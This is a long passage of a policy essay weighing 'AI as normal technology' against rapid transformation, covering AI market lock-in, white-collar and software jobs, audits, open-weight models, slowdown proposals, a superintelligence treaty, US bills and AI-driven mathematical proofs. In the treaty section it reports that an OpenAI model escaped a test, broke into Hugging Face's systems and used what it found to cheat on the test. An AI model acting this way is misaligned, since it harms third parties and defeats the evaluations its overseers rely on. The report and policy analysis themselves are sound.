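In October, Mensch complained mainly that two or three companies would end up controlling AI. Those companies currently compete fiercely. The analyst Benedict Evans observed in July that the leading laboratories overtake one another every month or two and none can hold a lead (Evans, 2026). Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

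Narayanan and Kapur think this competition would eventually eliminate the profits from selling access to models. They rely on the Bertrand paradox, a result in economics. If two firms sell identical products, each can win all the customers by charging slightly less than the other, so they keep cutting prices until the price only just covers the cost of producing one more unit. That leaves nothing to cover their upfront spending. Leading AI models are unusually close to this case because they perform similarly, cost similar amounts to train and are easy to swap.

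This often happened to companies that built earlier networks. In the late 1990s telecoms companies increased the capacity of their networks 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices collapsed, and investors lost about $2 trillion, but the public went on using the cables for decades. AI chips would be less useful after a crash because they go out of date so quickly.

Not everyone accepts the comparison. Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge a colleague's argument that regulation, more than competition, kept railways and electricity companies from making large profits. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects scarce computing power to keep AI companies' margins high. Anthropic's third quarter counts slightly against this view, since the shortage raised the company's costs.

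Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to protect themselves by selling products that are harder to replace than a model. A firm can swap one model for another in an afternoon, but it can't so easily replace a system that has stored years of its documents, learned its procedures and been connected to its other software. They think the most powerful version would be a "digital worker" embedded in every team, which would hold so much knowledge about the firm that the firm could never get rid of it. Staff may also forget how to do the work without it.

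This has begun. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that more than half of Anthropic's large customers used both its models and at least one of its own applications in the third quarter, up from about 30% in late 2025. But using two products from one company is weak evidence that a customer can't easily leave it. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) notes that most of Anthropic's revenue still comes from charging for the text its models process. We can't infer much from that either, because a company can charge for a digital worker in the same way.

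Lock-in is another answer to Marcus. Narayanan and Kapur say that the rapid build-out would make no economic sense without the promise of lock-in. On their account, investors are betting more on customers being unable to switch suppliers than on AGI. Investors lose their money if the bet fails, but its success would mean years of higher prices for every hospital and ministry that depends on AI.

They set aside the possibility that one company gets far ahead by using AI to improve AI. They call this highly implausible, and add that governments must in any case plan for a world where it doesn't happen. The second point is reasonable, but it doesn't address what follows if one company does gain a lasting lead. That company could charge high prices without locking customers in, because no rival would have anything as good. Rules that let customers move their data and instructions to a competitor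 would be nearly useless in that case, though well worth having if competitors stay close.

### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, reported that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than they would expect if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. The number of white-collar jobs has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report the researchers' view that firms are mostly hiring fewer people rather than laying people off.

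The estimated gap depends heavily on the assumed growth trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, found a gap twice as large. He looked at a somewhat different set of industries and projected forward their 2015–2019 growth rate of 1.9% a year. Those were good years, whereas the period from 2005 includes a severe recession. If Levanon had assumed growth of 1.4% instead, his estimate would have been more than a million jobs lower.

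Neither figure for the gap shows what caused it. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom as possible explanations. Levanon replies that such effects should fade, while the gap keeps widening across banking, law, consulting and insurance. He also points out that less than a tenth of the gap comes from the information industry, where one would expect to find the technology firms that overhired.

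The timing suggests that AI did not cause the whole gap. White-collar employment began to fall in 2023, when chatbots could draft an email but could do very little work unaided. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study in which advertisements for jobs exposed to AI began to decline in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The rise in interest rates fits that timing better. AI could still have become the main cause later. Researchers could test this by checking whether the gap grew faster after firms adopted agents, and whether it grew most in the firms that used them most.

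Other studies disagree with one another:

- Boesler, in *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI*, reports official figures for 18 exposed occupations. Employment in them fell 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8%. Customer service lost 130,000 jobs, or 4.8%.
- University of Maryland's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026) describes an analysis of 155 million job advertisements that found no link between AI adoption and falling demand for workers. The share of advertisements for entry-level jobs rose to 12.6% in 2025.
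- Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from an investment firm, found no effect on employment but slower growth in real wages in occupations that use AI heavily, especially for people on low pay.

The Burning Glass report found that in the year to June 2026, the share of entry-level advertisements was 3–8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely. This doesn't strictly contradict the Maryland result, which covers all industries and an earlier period. Edlich and Slok's result suggests that job counts can miss harm to workers, because AI could make workers worse off without putting any of them out of work.

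AI has probably reduced hiring in some office jobs, but nobody can say with much confidence whether AI accounts for a tenth of the 1.5 million or most of it.

### Software engineers

Programmers adopted AI quickly, so software engineering should be one of the first professions it replaces, if it replaces any. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't. They say it speeds up writing the code but not deciding what to build or taking responsibility for the result. They also looked at companies that blamed layoffs on AI and in each case found a more ordinary explanation. Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs after more than tripling its staff during the pandemic. Snap cut 1,000 while an activist investor was demanding savings.

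Surveys support Narayanan and Kapoor. In one survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had done so because of AI they were already using. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a reason. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 workers out of about 25,000. Companies may have reasons not to tick the box, however, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that layoffs are the wrong place to look, because AI mostly affects hiring.

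A study by Federal Reserve economists found that the number of software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over five years, that adds up to roughly 14% fewer engineers than there would have been. Some of the missing engineers may be working for themselves, which the study couldn't measure.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand to recover because people want more software when it is cheaper. Anthropic is an encouraging example. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, yet its staff grew by about 170% in a year. However, its revenue grew about 1,200%, and very few employers will have that much growth to support hiring.

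The strongest reply is that this time AI could do the new jobs as well. theahura (2026) sets this out as a short proof in *AI is not a normal technology*. Suppose AI can do everything better than a person, and that AI gets any job it does better. Then AI takes all the existing jobs, then any new jobs this creates, and so on. Factory machines couldn't take the new jobs they created, because a loom that put weavers out of work couldn't also work as a loom mechanic.

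An economist might object to the second assumption. People can keep working alongside something that is better at every task if there isn't enough of it to do all the work, just as a lawyer who types faster than a typist still employs one. Their pay could still fall, though. If AI can do an hour of accounting for $2, firms have little reason to pay a person more than $2 for the same work.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the first assumption, since they expect people to keep moving on to decisions that are too hard for AI. But people can do this only as long as such decisions exist. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the deciding and delivering parts of the job resist automation for reasons other than AI's limited abilities. Yet one of their reasons for keeping people in charge of delivery is that today's AI is so unreliable, which is itself a limit on its abilities and one that companies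 are working on.

The law could still require a person to be responsible for every product, which would preserve some jobs. The number would depend on how much one person can supervise. A rule that an engineer must sign every bridge design would keep many engineers employed if checking a design takes a month, but few if it takes an hour.

The claim that AI won't replace software engineers is a forecast about AI's abilities, and strong AGI would probably make it false. There is good evidence that AI hasn't replaced them yet, but that evidence can't establish whether it will.

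### Where the AGI forecast matters

Governments can deal with several industrial problems without a view on AGI. Ohio's rule for data centres works whether or not AGI is coming, and a statistics office can measure which employers have stopped hiring. Someone who can't find a first job in 2026 needs help with the rent whether the cause is AI or interest rates. Critics such as Mensch have their best argument in these cases for dealing with the problems now.

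The forecast matters most to those who must commit for years, such as a pension fund buying a data-centre company's bonds or a student choosing a degree. It also affects how much disruption a country should prepare for. If AI takes 40 years to spread through the professions, firms can cut jobs there mainly by not replacing people who retire, but if it takes five, most of the people affected will be mid-career.

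The consequences of losing entry-level jobs also depend on which view is right. A firm that hires no junior accountants this year will be short of experienced accountants in 2036 unless AI can do their work by then.

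## Where the two views call for different policies

Governments can leave the argument about AGI to researchers except where the normal-technology view and the rapid-transformation view call for different laws. In those cases, a government that adopts one view has more or less chosen a policy, and a wrong forecast could do serious harm.

### What both camps recommend

In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the "AI 2027" forecasters listed policies they all support, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, and that people should therefore treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Each policy on the list makes sense on both views, though often for different reasons:

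| Policy | Why it helps if change is slow | Why it helps if change is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Companies disclose safety measures and incidents | Regulators learn which uses go wrong | Outsiders get some warning of dangerous abilities |
| Independent auditors test models | Buyers can check a company's claims | Someone outside the company looks for misalignment while people can still correct it |
| Governments hire technical experts | Officials can help other industries prepare | Officials can recognise an emergency |
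| AI doesn't control critical systems | Unreliable software can't shut down a power grid | A misaligned system has less power to misuse |
| Governments watch for secret acceleration | They would find out early if this view was wrong | One company can't race ahead without anyone else knowing |
| Useful AI spreads through the economy | The benefits come only from use | Defenders get practice with AI before they face worse attacks |

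Some of this agreement may not last. The forecasters fear AI more than Narayanan and Kapoor do, yet they are open to letting it make important decisions once developers have rigorously shown that it is aligned or under control. They also consider alignment essential for strong AGI, because they expect every other form of control to fail as AI becomes superhuman, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor see alignment as one useful defence among several.

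Agreement among experts hasn't led quickly to law either. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the shared proposals had produced no concrete federal action. In September the heads of six large technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that includes safety audits, but it is voluntary (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). The White House has since given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

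Audits also have a limit that neither camp's reasons address. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, says that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools (Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026)). If an auditor finds a dangerous flaw, someone needs the authority to make the company fix it or keep the model off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor are much warier than the other camp of giving officials that authority.

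### Restriction or resilience

A government can try to limit who has powerful AI, as it does with nuclear weapons, or it can build resilience by strengthening society's defences so that misuse does less harm. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued since their original essay that people can keep control of AI without drastic government intervention. In the May essay they defined such "extraordinary" intervention as restricting people before there is clear evidence of harm, burdening people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypassing the normal process of making laws. They don't rule it out, but think it needs a much stronger justification.

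The order that took Fable offline a month later had all three features: it came before any attack, it cut off hospitals as well as hackers, and no other agency reviewed it.

Their main objection to restriction is that it wouldn't work for long. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get, yet stopping the spread of bombs has still taken a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no equivalent of uranium, and rivals can match the best models within months. To gain more time, a government would have to license models, restrict open weights, and perhaps control where researchers can work. If someone then invented a cheaper way to train models, a society that had relied on restriction would be unprepared.

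Narayanan and Kapoor's best precedent for resilience is computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing of schools, hospitals and power grids. They also propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help guard against biological attacks whether or not the attacker used AI. They admit that past transitions were painful, and that teenagers once brought down some of the largest websites.

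The best argument for restriction is that some attacks have no quick defence. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, but protecting people against a new virus takes much longer. Even if AI designed a vaccine within hours, factories would still have to make it and nurses would have to inject it. It is also hard to say what resilience against strong AGI would involve, since the system might be better at finding gaps in the defences than people were at closing them.

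For lesser dangers, the two policies work best together. Suppose a hospital needs a year to replace its vulnerable software, and restrictions keep a new hacking tool from criminals for four months. If the hospital starts immediately, it will be exposed for eight months instead of twelve. If it waits until criminals have the tool, the restrictions will have achieved nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders time in this way.

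How much to rely on restriction therefore depends on how long it can delay attackers and whether defenders can use the delay. Security specialists can estimate both for hacking or biological weapons without taking a view on AGI, but not for strong AGI itself, because nobody has experience defending against it.

### Open-weight models

The two views conflict most over open-weight models, because a developer can't recall a model after releasing it, and anyone with a copy can train it further to remove the safeguards.

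People who favour publishing models reply that open models let a small country or a university run and study AI without a company's permission. They also doubt that a ban in one country would achieve much while laboratories elsewhere publish models almost as good. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available and think society should plan for that.

The right policy on open models depends mainly on whether people could recover from the worst harm a new one might do. If AI improves gradually, each open model will be only slightly more dangerous than the last, and people can learn from the harm earlier ones did. But if AI research accelerates sharply, a single release could be far more dangerous than anyone has prepared for.

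A developer could reduce this risk by offering a model only as an online service for several months, then publishing it if testers found nothing serious. The delay would do little harm if change is slow, since most firms take years to reorganise around a new model. But it would protect the world only if every leading laboratory did the same.

### Slowing development

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. Their main reason for pacing is to reduce existential risk.

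On 30 November, Amodei proposed a milder version, under which companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help train its successors, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He also said that Anthropic would delay training its own next model by at least six weeks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he opposes a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely.

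California's governor has recommended going further, by letting the state limit how much computing power a company devotes to AI that does AI research. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that any such limit has to be in place within nine months, because AI might be doing nearly all of that research by next summer. Someone who expects decades of gradual change would see no reason to hurry.

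People who expect a rapid transformation think slowing down gives safety researchers time to understand each system before it helps build a more capable one. Those who see AI as a normal technology think the world's bottlenecks already provide most of that time, and that a slowdown delays useful products. Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing change can provide valuable time, but criticise people who treat slowing down as the main way to keep society safe.

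Amodei's waiting period is less divisive than it looks. It would put a minimum on what Ord calls the generation time, the time before an improved model can help to build the next. Suppose the wait is 90 days and the company can't do useful work on the successor in the meantime:

| Generation time without the rule | Generation time with the rule | Reduction in the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15 months | 20% |
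| 6 months | 9 months | 33% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 50% |
| 1 month | 4 months | 75% |

The rule would slow progress only a little if each generation took a year, but a great deal if AI began to improve itself every month. A government could therefore adopt it without being confident in either view. The rule would be hard to enforce because a company might make many small improvements to an old model and deny that it had a new one. Regulators would need a definition of "new" that was hard to evade.

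Many opponents of a slowdown fear that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. Chinese laboratories train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation), use methods that Americans have already shown to work, and sometimes rely on stolen secrets, so they would slow down too if American companies did. ChinaTalk concludes that if American companies were restricted, the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it.

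This is a good reply to the assumption that China would carry on at the same speed, but it applies better to a modest slowdown than to a long pause. During a long pause, Chinese laboratories could catch up and then have to make their own discoveries. Nobody knows how well they would do this, because they have rarely needed to.

### A treaty against superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, founder of the non-profit Control AI, wants a global ban on AI that could outsmart and overpower people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*. In September, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*.

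The best argument for a treaty is that a country that stops alone may lose the race, while a mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct it. Miotti called for one in the magazine Persuasion. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford about the social effects of AI, replied in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that the proposal can't work. He writes that no test separates superintelligent systems from today's, or research that leads to superintelligence from research that doesn't, so an effective ban would have to stop all advanced AI research, including work that might produce vaccines against the viruses people fear AI could design.

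In Kaplan's account, Miotti would enforce the treaty by using satellites and other intelligence to look for large data centres. Kaplan objects that a data centre might be streaming films or processing Amazon orders, and compares the plan to assuming that every speedboat off South America carries drugs.

The objection about definitions is strong if the treaty bans "superintelligence" without defining it. But negotiators could ban something easier to measure, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. They would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved, and it might eventually cover ordinary companies.

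The objection about data centres is weaker. A uranium enrichment plant can also supply either a power station or a bomb, and inspectors find out which by measuring the uranium on site. They could inspect data centres too, though computer records are easier to fake than uranium.

Kaplan also thinks the treaty addresses an imaginary danger, because computers have only the goals people give them. He cites an OpenAI model that escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and told the model to attempt advanced attacks. The model used what it found to cheat on the test, then finished the task and reported its results.

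The model broke into another company's computers to score better on a test. He is right that it was not pursuing goals of its own, but a more capable system could do much more damage in the same way without having such goals either.

Kaplan dismisses superintelligence as a fantasy, but he would still like a licensing regime in which independent experts monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. This goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor, who fear that licensing would lead to ever wider government control.

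Supporters of the treaty must believe both that superintelligence is coming soon and that nobody will learn to control it in time. Amodei expects very powerful AI soon but rejects a ban because he thinks companies can build it safely.

### Three American bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

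- The FRONTIER Act has the lightest requirements. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes the July version, which made developers publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and would have overridden many state laws until its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, revised it in November (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).
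- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet government safety standards. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that it includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model.

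The next table sorts the main provisions by whether they depend on the AGI premise, meaning the belief that AI may soon approach strong AGI or automate its own research:

| Provision | Proposal | Does it need the AGI premise? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports | FRONTIER, SAFE AI | No. Regulators need them for hacking and ordinary failures |
| Outside testing | All three | No. Buyers and the public benefit from checks on any powerful product |
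| Power to block a dangerous model | All three | No. A model that helps people build weapons would be reason enough |
| Approval before every release | MONITOR | No, though the premise makes the delay easier to justify. Drugs need approval too |
| Liability for a model's unintended actions | SAFE AI | No. A company whose agent breaks into a computer has already caused harm |
| Tests before a company uses a model internally | SAFE AI | Partly. Agents can already escape from a company, but the tests matter most if AI does the company's research |
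| Required levels of human oversight | SAFE AI | Partly. Oversight catches ordinary mistakes, but a ban on fully automated AI research needs the premise |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | SAFE AI | Yes. Without it, regulators could judge each model by what it can do |

A legislator who considers AGI a distraction could therefore support most of these provisions, but might still oppose the bills because of the cost or distrust of the officials who would enforce them.

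The timing of the SAFE AI Act is odd. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would take effect in September 2028. If AI can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecast in its November 2026 update, the limits on growth would come after the acceleration they are meant to prevent. If change is slow, 18 months is a reasonable time to hire evaluators and write standards, but the limits on growth are hardly necessary.

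### Acting on a modest chance of disaster

The case for restricting AI can rest on even a small chance of catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes a precautionary argument much like Price's, that if a loss would be large enough, even a tiny reduction in its probability is extremely valuable. In a world of eight billion people, cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would save 800,000 lives on average. Some insiders think the danger is much greater than 1 in 10,000. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to Associated Press.

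Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think that existing kinds of AI can make other disasters more likely, for instance if an AI arms race between great powers raises the risk of war. Their argument doesn't depend on AGI, so someone who calls AGI a distraction could accept it as a reason to pay attention to catastrophe in general.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a July 2024 essay, "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy". Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have records of past impacts and a good theory of how asteroids move. Nobody has either for extinction caused by AI, so the estimates rest on judgement. A forecaster's record on elections is little evidence that they can tell a 1% chance of extinction from a 0.01% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of an estimate it can't justify.

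That is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, including Amodei's, but not to assume the risk is negligible, because an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. Governments also take precautions against dangers they can't quantify. In 1963, nobody could calculate the chance of an accidental nuclear war, but the American and Soviet governments sensibly set up a hotline.

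A government can often decide without a precise estimate by working out how likely a disaster would have to be to justify a policy. If the policy costs *C* and would remove a fraction *f* of the risk of a loss *L*, it is worthwhile when the probability is greater than

*C* / (*f* × *L*)

Suppose the loss would be $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. If audits cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk, they are worthwhile when the probability is above 0.1%. They would still be worthwhile if Amodei's estimate were a hundred times too high. If a worldwide pause cost $5 trillion and also removed a tenth of the risk, it would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much stronger against a pause than against audits.

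The formula has the same weakness as Price's argument, because a large enough *L* can make almost any policy look worthwhile, and extinction would be far worse than a loss of $100 trillion. Because money and expertise are limited, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) would deal with more urgent harms first, though it accepts that extreme risks are possible.

The formula also requires a value for *f*, which may be even harder to estimate than the risk itself, since a policy can backfire. A ban on open-weight models might keep a weapon from terrorists, but it might also deprive hospitals of the tools they need to defend themselves. If the second effect is larger, *f* is negative, and a larger *L* makes the ban worse.

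## What evidence would separate the two views

Most of what AI does before 2029 will probably fit both views. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of the two camps looked for a strong disagreement about the near future. Asterisk reports that they found none, to their surprise, because their predictions for the next few years largely overlapped. Even an impressive event can't show which side is right if both expected it. To separate the views, we need an observation that one makes much more likely than the other does.

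### How much an observation should count

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the effect that an observation should have on someone's beliefs:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation on one view ÷ chance of it on the other)

Suppose you start with even odds between the two views. The percentages in this table are invented:

| Chance if rapid transformation is right | Chance if AI is normal technology | Ratio | Your belief in rapid transformation afterwards |
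|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 53% |
| 30% | 3% | 10 | 91% |

An observation that was likely under both views should barely change your mind, but one that was unlikely under both can change it a lot, because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. It would take about 20 independent observations, each with a probability of 90% under one view and 80% under the other, to match a single observation with probabilities of 30% and 3%. Pieces of news about AI are rarely independent, since one new training method can raise scores on dozens of tests at once.

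The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who gave rapid transformation only a 10% chance would end at 53% after the stronger observation, so two reasonable people could still disagree after seeing the same strong evidence.

The stronger observation is also much less informative if it doesn't happen. Its absence is 70% likely under the rapid-transformation view and 97% likely under the other, so it would lower your belief in rapid transformation only from 50% to 42%. The fact that AI still hasn't done something is therefore strong evidence against a view only if, under that view, AI would probably have done it by now.

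### Tests and errands

The joint essay of November 2025 contains the best set of recorded predictions, because authors from both camps signed it. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore the best humans on every test leading companies then used to advertise their models. They also included ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test not yet released. In November 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% in the standard one. The prediction is holding up well so far, but it hardly separates the two views because both camps made it.

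The camps disagree about what high scores will lead to. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. When the essay came out, the three forecasters' median dates for strong AGI, which by definition would leave few such jobs, were 2030, 2033 and 2035. These predictions conflict, but nobody can check them for years.

The prediction about errands is hard to test. The authors said only that it wouldn't surprise them much if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029, so neither success nor failure would refute them. A footnote to the essay gives timelines that are easier to test. The forecasters think developers will fix such failures plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. If AI runs ordinary errands dependably by 2031, that will count against Narayanan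 and Kapoor, and if it still can't by 2036, that will count against the forecasters.

Errands are hard for an unreliable system because every step has to go right. Suppose booking a trip takes 50 steps and the AI gets each one right 99% of the time. If it can't recover from a mistake, it will book only 61% of trips. To book 99% of them, it would have to get each step right 99.98% of the time. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so skill at recovering may matter more than accuracy at each step.

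Figures from OpenAI suggest that agents still need help with long tasks. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that a person intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that the company's agents completed successfully. Those people were AI researchers, who are unusually good at spotting where an agent has gone wrong, and someone using an agent to book a holiday would be less able to help.

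### The new mathematics

The authors also predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Three famous mathematical results of 2026 put that prediction in doubt, as does a less famous one:

- Navier–Stokes. These equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether they could "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow reaches infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved in September that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.
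- The Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture of 1859 says, roughly, that prime numbers are spread out as evenly as they could be. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November.
- VP ≠ VNP. The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum of products of its entries. It looks almost the same as the determinant, which computers can calculate quickly. Models at Anthropic and OpenAI proved that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent, as Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979.
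- Minimum spanning trees. These are the cheapest networks that connect a set of points. Three computer scientists used GPT-6.2 Astra to find a method whose running time is guaranteed to grow only in proportion to the size of the problem.

To score the prediction, we need to know how much people guided each result.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how its proof was found. On 1 September, staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which an American institute had offered $1 million each. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, some groups of agents tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they don't. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50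 hours. Staff thought this made Navier–Stokes look promising, so they moved agents over from other problems and gave them the new solution. They also used a coding tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, and the proof came 88 hours after the start.

People therefore acted somewhat like the director of a research institute, choosing the problem, deciding how many agents should work on it and making sure that the groups shared ideas. By OpenAI's account, though, the agents produced the mathematics. They also had a good starting point, since they relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medalist, said everyone had agreed that this would be the next Millennium problem to be solved, according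 to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

Alpöge was more closely involved in the Riemann proof. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, found two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and steered Claude towards the corresponding setting for whole numbers. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced" him. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admits he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. Outsiders can't tell exactly who did what because he has not published his prompts, but Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* concludes that Claude was not working autonomously.

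The two results in computer science seem to have needed less guidance. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic's paper on VP ≠ VNP lists an internal Claude model as its author and credits it with the discovery. The credit alone doesn't show how the company prompted the model or how many attempts failed. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, and Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks the two use similar techniques. He also quotes the computer scientists who worked on spanning trees as writing that AI generated all their main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The scientists then checked, simplified and clarified the argument. They used a model that OpenAI had already released, so this kind of work no longer requires a laboratory's unreleased models.

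| Result | What people did | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Chose the problem, moved agents to it and passed ideas between groups | Found the proof and translated it into computer-checkable form |
| Riemann hypothesis | Supplied the opening ideas and steered | Worked out crucial later steps |
| VP ≠ VNP | Posed the problem in 1979 | Made the discovery, according to Anthropic |
| Spanning trees | Checked and simplified the argument | Had the main ideas |

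People had posed all these problems, most of them decades earlier, so none of the results shows AI deciding what is worth discovering. But most scientists work on questions that other people posed. If a student proved VP ≠ VNP after a supervisor assigned the problem, we would say the student had discovered the proof independently. By that standard, the prediction failed in mathematics more than two years early. It may still hold for sciences that require experiments.

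### What the proofs say about the two views

Both camps made this prediction, so both were wrong, though not equally. The forecasters said they barely agreed with this part of the essay, because they thought strong AGI might arrive in 2027. Faster progress than expected therefore favours their view.

AI progress on famous mathematical problems is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view than the fame of the problems suggests, because their argument never depended on slow progress in AI methods. The limits on new knowledge that they described in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute come from the need for experiments on people and organisations, such as drug trials and tests of economic policy. Mathematics requires no such experiments, so we would expect those limits to matter least there.

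Forecasters outside the two camps did badly too. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that in July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and that they expected one in about 2035 just before Alpöge announced a proof. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 just 35 days earlier. According to Understanding AI, expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

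These misses are a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI won't soon be able to do something. But we can't work out from them how far to move between the two views, because neither camp had published a probability for a proof in 2026. If the forecasters would have said 10% and Narayanan and Kapoor 2%, the proof should multiply the odds on rapid transformation by five, but if Narayanan and Kapoor would have said 8%, it should hardly change them.

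Aaronson gives a real example of a modest update. Many experts saw VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for the much more famous conjecture that P ≠ NP, which says that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. After the proof of VP ≠ VNP, he raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%. His odds rose from 19 to 1 to 24 to 1, a factor of about 1.3. He thought the result was astonishing but only weak evidence for P ≠ NP.

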